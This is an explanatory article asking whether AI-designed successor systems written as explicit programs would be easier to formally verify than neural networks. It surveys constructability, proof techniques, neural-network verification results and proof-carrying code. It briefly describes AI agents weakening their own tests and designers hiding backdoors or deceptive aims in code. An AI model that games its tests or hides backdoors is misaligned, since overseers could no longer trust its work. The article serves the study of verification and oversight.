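# Would AI-designed successors built as explicit programs be easier to verify than neural networks?

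## What is being proposed, and what does it mean to verify a program or a network?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. A neural network is a long series of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions, and its behaviour depends on numerical weights, of which a large model has billions. A training procedure sets these weights by repeatedly measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones and adjusting the weights slightly. An explicit program follows instructions in a programming language, which people and other programs can read. People have formally verified some explicit programs, meaning they have proved mathematically that each program meets a precise description of its task for every input the description covers.

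AI systems now do part of the work of designing AI systems. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, with no part fully autonomous. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026. If this continues, some future systems will be successors, meaning AI systems designed wholly or largely by an earlier AI system. An AI system that writes code well could write its successor as an explicit program instead of writing code that trains another neural network.

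### The constructability proposal

In a 2024 post, Segerie and Gédéon of the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA in France proposed a way of doing this called "constructability", or AI safety via pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that other people review before merging it. The method starts with a plainly coded system, which language models extend one feature or correction at a time, each as a pull request. Other language models review the changes, automatic tests check the individual modules, and the whole system runs in simulation before people audit it.

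The AI that writes the code is itself a neural network, and nobody can guarantee that it is safe. It therefore stays confined to a laboratory, and only the audited code leaves. The plan also needs a multinational agreement that keeps other powerful AI systems confined. Its proposers consider such an agreement unstable.

Segerie and Gédéon prefer code mainly because a reviewer can inspect it. A program can have one part that evaluates the current situation and another that sets the system's aim, which makes a backdoor or an unwanted aim easier to spot. Version-control software records which change introduced which behaviour. They would also accept shallow networks for small, narrow tasks such as recognising a simple visual feature. They prefer many specialised systems to one general system. For example, a household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the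 dog.

They describe the post as armchair reasoning and the method as "still speculative". They think their argument for safety is weaker than their argument for feasibility. One of their working hypotheses is that they can neglect "deep deception". For a general superhuman system, the only remedy they know of is formal proof inside very large simulations.

Segerie and Gédéon's argument for feasibility depends on whether a system must be built like a network, with everything connected to everything, to perform in a general and human-like way. They call this question "non-connectionism scalability". If it must, the proposal fails however well AI systems write code. One reason for doubt is that human programmers never produced a strong Go player or a good general image classifier without deep learning. Segerie and Gédéon answer that people write code slowly and not especially well, so competent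 AI models might succeed where people did not. They cite a forecast that an AI developer in 2030 could run enough copies of its model to do 1.8 million years of human work, and they estimate that Google's codebase took about 0.6 million years. To bound the size of the program, they consider a person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years. That person would have about 10 million concepts, which at ten lines of code each would take 100 million lines, roughly the size of macOS.

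These figures make it plausible that AI systems could write enough code, but they do not show that any human or machine would know what to write. Google's engineers could say what each component was for, whereas people recognise a face without being able to list the rules they use. The post's more direct evidence comes from the chess engine Stockfish and a small flower-recognition prototype.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already argued for a stricter version, in which people control the specification and AI writes the code and a proof that the code meets it, but never the program that checks the proof. They expect that powerful deployed systems of this kind will generally not be neural networks. They think a network's advantage is in learning, and that once training has found a good algorithm, conventional software can run it as efficiently.

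The two proposals use different standards of checking. Segerie and Gédéon want legible code, which they expect to be orders of magnitude easier to produce than proofs, and they doubt that proofs about the physical world are reliable. But legible code can still mislead a reader. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs that look innocent but do something malicious, often through what appears to be an ordinary mistake. To rule out every such trick, a reviewer has to rule out every bug, which requires something closer to proof.

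### What a proof about a sorting function consists of

Consider a function that sorts a list of numbers: given 3, 1, 2, it should return 1, 2, 3. To verify it, one first needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. An obvious candidate is "the output is in ascending order", or in symbols

out[i] ≤ out[j] whenever i < j.

A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. One could therefore give a valid proof that the function is correct. Adding "and contains the same items as the input" to the specification excludes this function, but the wording still needs care when items repeat. Given 2, 2, 1, a function that returns 1, 2 has kept every value but lost an item. The usual remedy is to require that every value occur as often in the output as in the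 input.

Computer scientists call a specification *vacuous* if it is so weak or so contradictory that proving it establishes nothing useful. A *specification gap* is the difference between what somebody proved and what people wanted to be true, and it can remain even when the specification is not vacuous. For example, a function that sorts text alphabetically can meet its specification and still put house number 10 before 9, if the computer stores the numbers as text.

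The program is insertion sort, one of the simplest sorting methods. It starts with an empty result list, takes the input items one at a time, and puts each into the result just before the first larger item, or at the end if there is none. The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at every step. Here the invariant is that after k steps the result contains exactly the first k items of the input, in ascending order.

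- At the start k is 0. The result is empty, so it is in order and contains the first zero items.
- Suppose the invariant holds after k steps, and the next item is x. The program puts x before the first larger item, so everything in front of x is at most x and everything behind it is larger. The result is still in order and has gained exactly one item.
- The program stops when it has used all n input items. At that point k equals n, and the invariant is the specification.

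The proof must also show that the program finishes, because a function that runs forever never returns a wrong answer. Insertion sort finishes because each step uses up one input item and the input is finite. Together these arguments establish *functional correctness*, which means that the program computes exactly what the specification describes. A proof that the function never crashes would be weaker, because a function that always returns an empty list never crashes either.

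Human readers can overlook a step that does not follow. In formal verification, the author therefore writes the proof in a *proof assistant*, software such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, in which every step must apply a stated rule of logic. A small program, the *proof checker*, then accepts or rejects the finished proof, whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares it to finding a needle in a haystack, which is hard even though recognising the needle is easy. This difference makes the strict proposal conceivable, because a person who could not follow an AI's proof, or even read all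 of it, could still run the checker.

A proof still depends on a *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be correct for the proof to guarantee how the program behaves. For the sorting function, this includes the checker, the specification and the assumptions about the hardware. If the proof concerns the source code, it also includes the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions. If any of these contains an error, the function may fail to sort even though the checker accepts its proof.

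A tester, by contrast, runs the function on chosen inputs and inspects the outputs, which gives information about those inputs and, by extrapolation, about similar ones. No one can test every input, since there are 2^320, or about 2 × 10^96, possible lists of just ten 32-bit numbers. If a designer had written a function that sorts correctly unless one particular number appears in the list, a random list of ten would expose it about once in 430 million trials. The invariant argument covers every list of every length in three short steps, and it would fail at the line that contains the trick.

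One advantage of testing over proof is that a test runs the real function on the real machine, including the compiler and hardware. Testing can also be effective without proof. Segerie and Gédéon count the database software SQLite among the most secure applications in wide use, and it has 590 lines of tests for every line of code but no proof of correctness. But SQLite's developers were not trying to get bad code past their own tests. Tegmark and Omohundro regard passing evaluations as necessary but not sufficient for safety when a capable designer's intentions are unknown.

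### Why it matters that an artifact has parts

A neural network is also literally a program, made up of a short piece of code that multiplies and adds, and a file of weights. Anyone could merge the two into a single source file with billions of lines such as "multiply the third input by 0.3127, subtract 1.08 times the fourth, and replace a negative result with zero". Every instruction would be readable, but the file would be no easier to verify than the network.

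Insertion sort is easy to verify because its insertion step has its own small specification: given an ordered list and an item, return an ordered list with that item added. The proof for the whole function relies only on this specification, not on how the step works, so a programmer who substituted a faster insertion step would need to prove only that the new step meets the specification. In a trained network, nobody has stated what an individual weight is for, and changing one weight can affect the output for many inputs.

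Tegmark and Omohundro roughly calculate how much such a division reduces the search. A search for a proof of length 2n has 2^(2n) candidates, while a search for two separate proofs of length n has only 2^n + 2^n. For n = 50, that is about 2 × 10^15 candidates instead of 10^30. The numbers are only illustrative, because practical proof search is far more efficient than trying every string, but large verification projects also depend on dividing proofs into smaller parts.

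This saves work only if the task can be divided in this way. An AI could write a successor in Python with millions of interacting special cases and no part that anyone could describe separately, in which case using Python would help very little. Segerie and Gédéon list divisibility among their untested assumptions. They note that a complex network may not decompose into isolated parts that people can review, and that even if it does, the parts may not be easy to understand.

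### Rice's theorem

A common objection holds that computer science has already ruled out verifying advanced AI. It rests on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes, not how it is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

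For example, no tool can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. Suppose such a tool existed. For any program A and input i, we could write a new program T that takes a list, runs A on i, discards the result, and then sorts the list by insertion. T sorts correctly if A stops on i, and never returns anything if A runs forever, so the tool's answer for T would show whether A stops on i. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input (the halting problem), so the tool cannot exist.

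Writers on AI safety still rely on the theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof as one of the classical results behind its first part. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to a "judge" function that marks each output of an AI system as acceptable or not, showing that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system's outputs will all be acceptable. Writers disagree about whether the theorem applies to every trait of interest. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that it cannot in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable for an arbitrary machine.

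Taken literally, the theorem is not a reason to prefer networks to programs, or programs to networks. A single pass through an ordinary feed-forward network always halts, and its input has a fixed size of L bits. As Melo and colleagues observe, one could in principle use the judge to check all 2^L inputs, which makes the question decidable. Doing so is impractical, because even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 6,272 bits, which gives about 10^1888 possible inputs. A network run in a loop, as in an AI agent, is also no longer guaranteed to halt unless a counter stops the loop after a fixed number of steps.

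The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but people who want to verify a successor need a proof only for the program in front of them, and they can refuse any program that comes without one. They will reject some correct programs, which the designer can then rewrite in a form that is easier to prove. Melo and colleagues similarly conclude that a designer can start with a finite set of components and operations that have proofs, and combine them into an unlimited number of systems that have the desired property by construction.

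Some programmers already work under such restrictions. A coding standard of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA, forbids recursion and requires every loop to have an upper bound that a tool can confirm, except a task's main loop, which must be marked as an exception. Insertion sort satisfies both rules if the length of the list is limited. Program T does not, because it runs an arbitrary program A as its first step. Many programs compute the same function, so a designer who must supply a proof can choose one with a short proof. Ordinary training selects a network's weights by their score on data, so anyone who wants a proof about the network has to look for it afterwards.

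## How much can already be proved about a neural network?

Several research groups build tools that automatically search for proofs about trained networks. The user supplies a network and a specification, which consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead describes the unsafe outputs, so the tool's task is to determine whether any allowed input produces one. Such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the specification.

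### Bounds and cases

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with two such units and one output,

y = relu(x) + relu(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

and suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method pushes intervals through the network layer by layer. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit returns something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct, but it is too loose to prove the claim. The calculation treats the two units as independent, although no value of x makes both of them return 1.

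Splitting on the sign of x removes the problem, because within each case the network is a linear function, which is easy to maximise. If x is at least 0, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1 and the claim holds.

The difficulty is the number of cases to check. A unit is undecided if the bounds allow its input to be either positive or negative, and n undecided units can require up to 2^n cases. With 300 undecided units, that is up to about 2 × 10^90 cases.

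Better bounds reduce the need to split. A tool can bound each unit's output with one straight line above it and another below, instead of with two numbers. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these two lines, x cancels and leaves 1, which is the true maximum of relu(x) + relu(−x), so no splitting is needed. In larger networks the bounds are usually somewhat loose, so the best tools also split cases. They adjust the lines to tighten the bounds, discard every case in which the bounds already prove the claim, and split the remaining cases again.

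Every known method for verifying neural networks takes exponential time in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every such network would also provide a fast way to solve many other problems that have no known fast method. But the worst case is not necessarily typical, and tools have improved a great deal on the networks that people actually try to verify.

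### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first produced a lookup table that scored each piece of advice in each situation. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's onboard computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate it in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for raising no alert and for turning weakly or strongly to the left or right. The system chooses the option with the lowest score.

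A network that approximates a table well on average can still be badly wrong in some situations. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties. One is that the score for "no alert" stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for the same networks nine years later. For all 186 combinations of property and network, three tools determined whether the property holds, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination. It holds in 139, and the tools found a counterexample in each of the other 47.

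### What the 2026 competition tested

Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP 2026 with 13 tools. Eight teams had entered the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each question consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it ran out of time.

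The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%) and gave one wrong answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 and gave no wrong answers. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The totals cover very different networks and questions. These are the winner's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Question | Settled |
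|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Do rewordings of a sentence stay in its class? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Do the ten properties hold? | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Does an image keep its class if every colour value changes by up to 1/255? | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Does an image keep its class under a small change? | 160 of 200 |
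| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Does an image keep its class if one or more pixels change slightly? | 18 of 18 |

Most of the questions about images concern local stability. For a particular image x and a small number ε, the tool has to show that the network gives the same class to every x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i.

This is useful against attackers who alter an image imperceptibly to change how the network classifies it. But a proof covers only the neighbourhood of one image and does not establish that the classification is right. The 18 results for VGG-16 each have these limits, so they are very far from proving that VGG-16 recognises the objects in photographs.

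The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled every question about VGG-16 and only 61.5% of those about the transformers. A small enough change to an image leaves most ReLU units on the same side of zero, so the verifier doesn't need to split those units into cases, even in a huge network. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also contain attention, which multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. These products are harder to bound tightly than ReLU units. The benchmark's designers kept the transformers small, with two or three layers, and the models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers also removed the images that a simple method could already verify, so the 61.5% covers only the harder cases.

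Another tool, ACT, is listed as scoring 100% on the vision transformers, but that score is difficult to assess. The benchmark's designers had also removed every image for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose tools that give unsound answers. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect.

This problem affects the whole competition. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but the rules do not require tools to output their proofs in a form that a small independent checker could check. The organisers name checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Until then, anyone relying on a proof has to trust the whole verification tool, and these tools have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

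Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In one benchmark, a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classifies 57% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. α,β-CROWN could prove that the network would still classify 35% of the test images correctly after any colour changes of up to 8/255.

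The sentence classifiers come closest to the concerns people have about chatbots. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. A separate, larger language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark takes several rewordings of each sentence, finds the smallest box that contains all their lists, and tests whether the classifier gives every point in the box the right class. The classifiers passed for 418 boxes and failed for 662. The 418 proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a rewording that nobody tried could fall outside the box.

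Language models are much larger than anything in the competition. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and over 10 million times as many as the vision transformers. A language model also runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and each token becomes part of the next input. A proof about a whole answer would have to carry its bounds through hundreds or thousands of runs.

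### Rounding errors

Most verification tools analyze networks as if they used exact real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so two machines with the same weights and input can produce different outputs. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe.

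Earlier competitions handled this by letting a counterexample violate the constraints slightly. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of one software package. If the output missed the unsafe region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. The organisers call this a compromise because a different implementation could still classify a borderline case differently.

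A tool can instead include the rounding in its bounds, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors. The proof then covers the rounded calculation, but the bounds are looser. Explicit programs have the same difficulty if they use floating-point numbers, but many can avoid it by calculating with integers.

### Proving more by understanding the network first

The competition tools don't require an explanation of how a network works. Some researchers have tried to obtain shorter or more informative proofs by first reverse-engineering the network, which is known as mechanistic interpretability. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained very small transformers to return the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, so running the network on all of them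 proves how accurate it is. A shorter proof can use the explanation that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof then only has to bound how far the weights depart from this pattern.

They compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. More faithful explanations of a network gave tighter guarantees of its accuracy. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that no explanation covered. Each leftover error was small, but because the errors had no known structure, a proof has to cover the case where they all combine in the worst way. This already weakens proofs about finding the largest of four numbers, and it is likely to be much worse in a language model.

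Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, worked with much larger models, including TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters in 22 blocks. The method extracts each block into a standard format and attaches a certificate that records how closely the extracted block reproduces the original. A theorem, which Andric proved in Lean, combines the errors of the blocks. If block i has an error of at most εᵢ, and block j can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor Lⱼ, then the error of the whole model is at most

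Σᵢ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j).

The theorem is sound, but it requires an error bound that holds for every input, and the certificates record only the largest error on a few prompts. The longer set contains ten prompts and 251 tokens. The magnification factors are also very large, between 10^5 and 10^6 for the five blocks that Andric lists. If every block had a factor of 10^5, the theorem would allow an error in the first block to grow by a factor of 10^105, but the largest deviation that Andric measured was about 2.

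The extracted blocks also contain the original weights, copied unchanged, so the rebuilt TinyLlama performs almost identically to the original and nobody understands it any better. This result doesn't show whether researchers can turn a network into a program with meaningful parts.

Other researchers have proved statements about *circuits*, small parts of a network that seem responsible for a particular behaviour. Hadad and colleagues showed that a circuit matches the full network throughout a region of inputs by joining the two into one larger network and using α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. They did this for image models of the size common in verification research. They also found that circuits other methods had selected by sampling could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to the input.

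Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, the solver could check circuits directly. One circuit selected either a single or a double closing quotation mark, and the solver confirmed that its selection was correct on all 128 possible inputs.

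The direct approach failed at the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, because the multiplications in attention made the constraints intractable. Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced the attention heads in the quotation-mark circuit with short explicit programs, and retrained only the weights attached to those programs. The solver verified the final circuit, which has three connections, on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

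Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check its answers. The solver also guaranteed that those answers stay the same under small changes to the circuit's final internal state. Somani makes no claim about other prompts, and he kept a counterexample from outside the list. The result also doesn't describe how the full model closes quotations. When he deleted the two relevant attention heads before replacing anything, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so other parts could do the same job. For closing brackets, which is the same task with different characters, the only circuit that passed the final test needed all 144 attention heads.

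Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied two attention heads in the first layer of the original GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. They tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same word if the numbers representing the words changed slightly. For changes of up to 0.0005, they succeeded for one head on all 60 test sentences and for the other on only one sentence. Inspecting single sentences had missed this difference. But by their own calibration, even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% as large as the smallest change that would replace one token with another. The proofs therefore cover no sentence other than the original, because such small changes to the numbers don't correspond to any other text. Proofs about small changes to an image are different in this respect, since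 the changed images are ones a camera might record.

### What more computing power would not solve

Some of these difficulties come from size and architecture. Better bounds and faster hardware cut the hardest ACAS Xu checks from days to under two minutes, and verifying the vision transformers may become routine in the same way. Nobody has shown that this progress will extend to networks with a trillion parameters, and the worst-case running time is still exponential, but the question is at least well defined.

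Suppose a tool could instantly settle any precisely stated question about any language model. A user could ask whether the model can ever output a particular password, or whether its answers are always valid Python, because a short program can test a text for either property. The user could not ask whether the model ever deceives anyone, because nobody has written a condition that separates deceptive texts from honest ones, and whether a text deceives also depends on what the reader believes and what is true.

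Image classification has a milder version of the same problem. Nobody can define a dog in terms of VGG-16's 150,528 input values, and anyone who could would have little need for the network. Local stability doesn't require such a definition, because it only compares the network's outputs on nearby inputs. The ACAS Xu properties specify more of the intended behavior, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and engineers know what advice they want for a distant, slow aircraft.

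Building a successor as an explicit program with separate parts could make its size less of an obstacle to verification, but someone would still have to define deception before anyone could prove that the program never deceives.

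## Can a proof make it unnecessary to trust the designer?

Nobody can yet define deception precisely enough to prove its absence, but people can define simpler kinds of harm, such as one program reading another's memory. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, used definitions of this kind to let a computer safely run code from a stranger. In their scheme, *proof-carrying code*, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. The recipient checks the proof and can ignore who wrote the program and why.

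Recipients more often rely on a digital signature, which only confirms who sent the code. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, objects that even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala gives an example in *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. A new maintainer took over event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and added a vulnerability that appeared only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. A signature would have confirmed that the code came from the maintainer.

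In this scheme, the recipient first publishes a safety policy that lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions under which it may perform them. A tool called a *verification-condition generator* then reads the program's machine instructions and produces a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The supplier looks for a proof of the formula and sends it with the code.

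The recipient runs the generator again on the code it received, so the supplier cannot substitute an easier formula. A small proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof. An accepted program can run any number of times, at full speed, with no further checks. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer matches it. An altered program that still passes is also safe.

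### A loop that reads an array

Necula's own worked example adds up a linked list. An array is simpler. Suppose n numbers are stored at the addresses a, a + 1, and so on up to a + n − 1, and the policy allows a program to read address x only if

a ≤ x < a + n.

A stranger supplies this program:

1. Set i to 0 and total to 0.
2. If i ≥ n, return total.
3. Add the number at address a + i to total.
4. Add 1 to i and go back to line 2.

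The generator works backwards through the instructions and collects what must be true before each one. At a loop it would go round forever, so the supplier has to state an invariant there. Here the supplier attaches the invariant 0 ≤ i to line 2. Line 4 must make the invariant true again, which requires 0 ≤ i + 1. Line 3 reads memory, which requires a ≤ a + i < a + n. The program reaches line 3 only if i < n, so the generator adds that as an assumption. The resulting formula has two parts:

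- When the loop starts, 0 ≤ 0.
- For every i, if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then a ≤ a + i, a + i < a + n, and 0 ≤ i + 1.

The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Adding a to both sides of 0 ≤ i gives the lower limit, and adding a to both sides of i < n gives the upper one.

If the programmer had written "i > n" in line 2, a common mistake, the program would read one number too many. The assumption in the second part would become i ≤ n, and a + i < a + n is false when i equals n, so no proof would exist and the recipient would never run the program.

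The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariant either. A supplier who claimed that i is always 0 could easily justify the memory read, but would also have to prove that i + 1 is 0, which is impossible. Leaving out the invariant would not help, because the formula would then have to hold even for values the program never reaches, such as i = −1.

The example treats numbers as exact integers. In real registers, numbers wrap around when they become too large, so a policy for a real processor must also describe that arithmetic.

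### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, programs that pick out the data packets an application needs, often a small fraction of those that reach the computer. Running a filter inside the operating system's kernel is much faster than handing every packet to the application, but a faulty or malicious program in the kernel can do serious damage. The standard solution at the time, the BSD Packet Filter, made people write filters in a restricted language without loops, and an interpreter in the kernel checked every memory access as the filter ran.

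Necula and Lee kept the same safety policy but wrote the filters by hand in assembly language and attached proofs. According to Necula, these filters ran ten times faster than equivalent BSD filters and twice as fast as filters in the safe subset of Modula-3, a high-level language. They were also faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts extra instructions into machine code to confine its memory accesses. The proofs were small, measured in bytes, and each took only milliseconds to check.

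The filters were easy to prove safe because they had no loops and so needed no loop invariants. Necula's list program had a loop, but simple rules based on the types of the data supplied its invariant. He expected invariants to be the main difficulty in general. A supplier can sometimes make the proof easier by changing the program, for instance by adding a run-time check before an array access, but Necula doubted that proving each program separately would scale to programs of realistic size. He thought a *certifying compiler* was more promising, because it translates a program from a safe language and produces a proof about the machine code as it goes. The company Cedilla Systems later built one for Java.

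### Why checking is easier than finding

The checker confirms that each step of the proof correctly applies a rule to earlier steps. It doesn't have to search for the next step or find an invariant such as 0 ≤ i. Necula represented proofs in a logical language so simple that a basic checker for it takes only a couple of pages of code.

Someone looking for the proof has to make all of those choices. No method can find a proof for every safe program, because of the undecidability results behind Rice's theorem. The scheme leaves the search to the supplier, who usually understands the program best and can spend months searching.

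Checking a proof takes little computation relative to the proof's length, but the proof may be very long. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, warns that handling substitutions carelessly makes proof size grow quadratically or even exponentially. A recipient can refuse proofs above a certain size, which gives the supplier a reason to find a shorter proof or write a simpler program.

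This division of labour is useful when the designer is cleverer than the recipient, or when the recipient has reason to distrust the designer. The checker gives the same result whether the proof came from a person, a compiler or one of the AI agents that now write proofs. Tests are weaker evidence here. Pesce (2026), in *Defending the Loop*, argues that an AI agent that improves its work in a loop will weaken its own tests if it is allowed to change them. He considers machine-checked proof the exception, because nobody can pass the check dishonestly while the proof's assumptions hold. Those assumptions matter more as the designer becomes more capable, because a more capable designer is better at finding a false one.

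### What the recipient still has to trust

The early work mostly enforced memory safety and type safety. Memory safety means a program accesses only the memory it is allowed to use, and type safety rules out errors such as treating a number as an address. These properties prevent many attacks, but a program can have both without doing its job. In the array example, a program that always returned 0 would pass.

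Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a more worrying case in 1984, which Chlipala retells in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*. An attacker changes a compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program, and adds this malicious code to any new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker installs the resulting compiler and then restores the original source code. The backdoor then survives every recompilation, although it appears in no source code.

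This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on reading a successor's source code, as Segerie and Gédéón propose. Proof-carrying code checks the machine code itself, so a compromised compiler can't hide an unsafe instruction. But a proof of memory safety wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a login program that accepts a secret master password if the program reads only its own memory. To rule out the backdoor, the policy would have to specify who may log in.

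Even a policy about the program's results can leave a malicious designer room to leak secrets. Chlipala considers an email server whose specification allows it to list a user's messages in any order. The server could order an employee's messages according to what is in the boss's inbox, leaking the boss's secrets to the employee while still meeting the specification. A malicious programmer might look for this kind of freedom, though an honest one would hardly think of it. Chlipala suggests defining a set of fully determined behaviours, each safe, and letting the designer pick one. The program then can't make new choices based on secrets it reads later.

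The recipient also had to trust the verification-condition generator. If it omitted the condition for some instruction, the supplier could give a valid proof of the wrong formula. In the Cedilla system, the generator was about 23,000 lines of C. The rules about data types were also a risk because their designers had proved them correct only on paper, if at all.

Appel and his colleagues at Princeton set out to do without the generator. They described the processor directly in logic, as a relation between the state of the machine before and after each instruction. A state consists of the registers r and the memory m. For an instruction that loads register i from the address in register j plus a constant c, the new state (r′, m′) must satisfy

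r′(i) = m(r(j) + c), and readable(r(j) + c),

with every other register and the whole memory unchanged. The second condition is the safety policy. A real processor would carry out a forbidden load, but in the logical model that load has no next state, so the model gets stuck. A program is safe if, wherever it sits in memory, it can never reach a state in which the model is stuck. For the array program this definition could replace the generated formula, and the supplier would have to prove from it everything that the generator used to take for granted.

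The description of a large part of the Sparc processor took about 1,600 lines of logic. It is much shorter than the generator, and it makes the machine's behavior explicit instead of leaving it implicit in C code. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, by Appel, Michael and colleagues, describes a minimal checker for such proofs, so the only software a recipient must trust is the logic, the safety definition and the checker itself.

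The supplier's side takes far more work. By 2001 the Princeton group had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, but still had only a tentative way to handle data that a program can modify after creating it, after being stuck on the problem for over a year. Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues (2004), in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, kept the generator and proved it sound in the proof assistant Isabelle. They tried their framework on a simple assembly language, with a policy against arithmetic overflow. The recipient has to trust Isabelle's checker but not the generator's code.

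No version of the scheme completely removes the need for trust. The hardware might not match its description, and the policy might permit something harmful. But the recipient can examine both the hardware and the policy before any successor exists, and neither depends on who designs it.

### A chain of successors

Suppose an AI system A designs B, B designs C, and so on. If people check each successor with the same checker and the same policy, the number of generations doesn't matter. The proof about C concerns C's code, so it is just as valid if B was unreliable. Mistakes therefore don't build up, though they could if each system vouched for the next.

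People may be too slow to check every generation themselves. They can then require two things of each program:

- It obeys the safety policy.
- It starts another program only if the fixed checker has accepted a proof that the other program meets both of these requirements.

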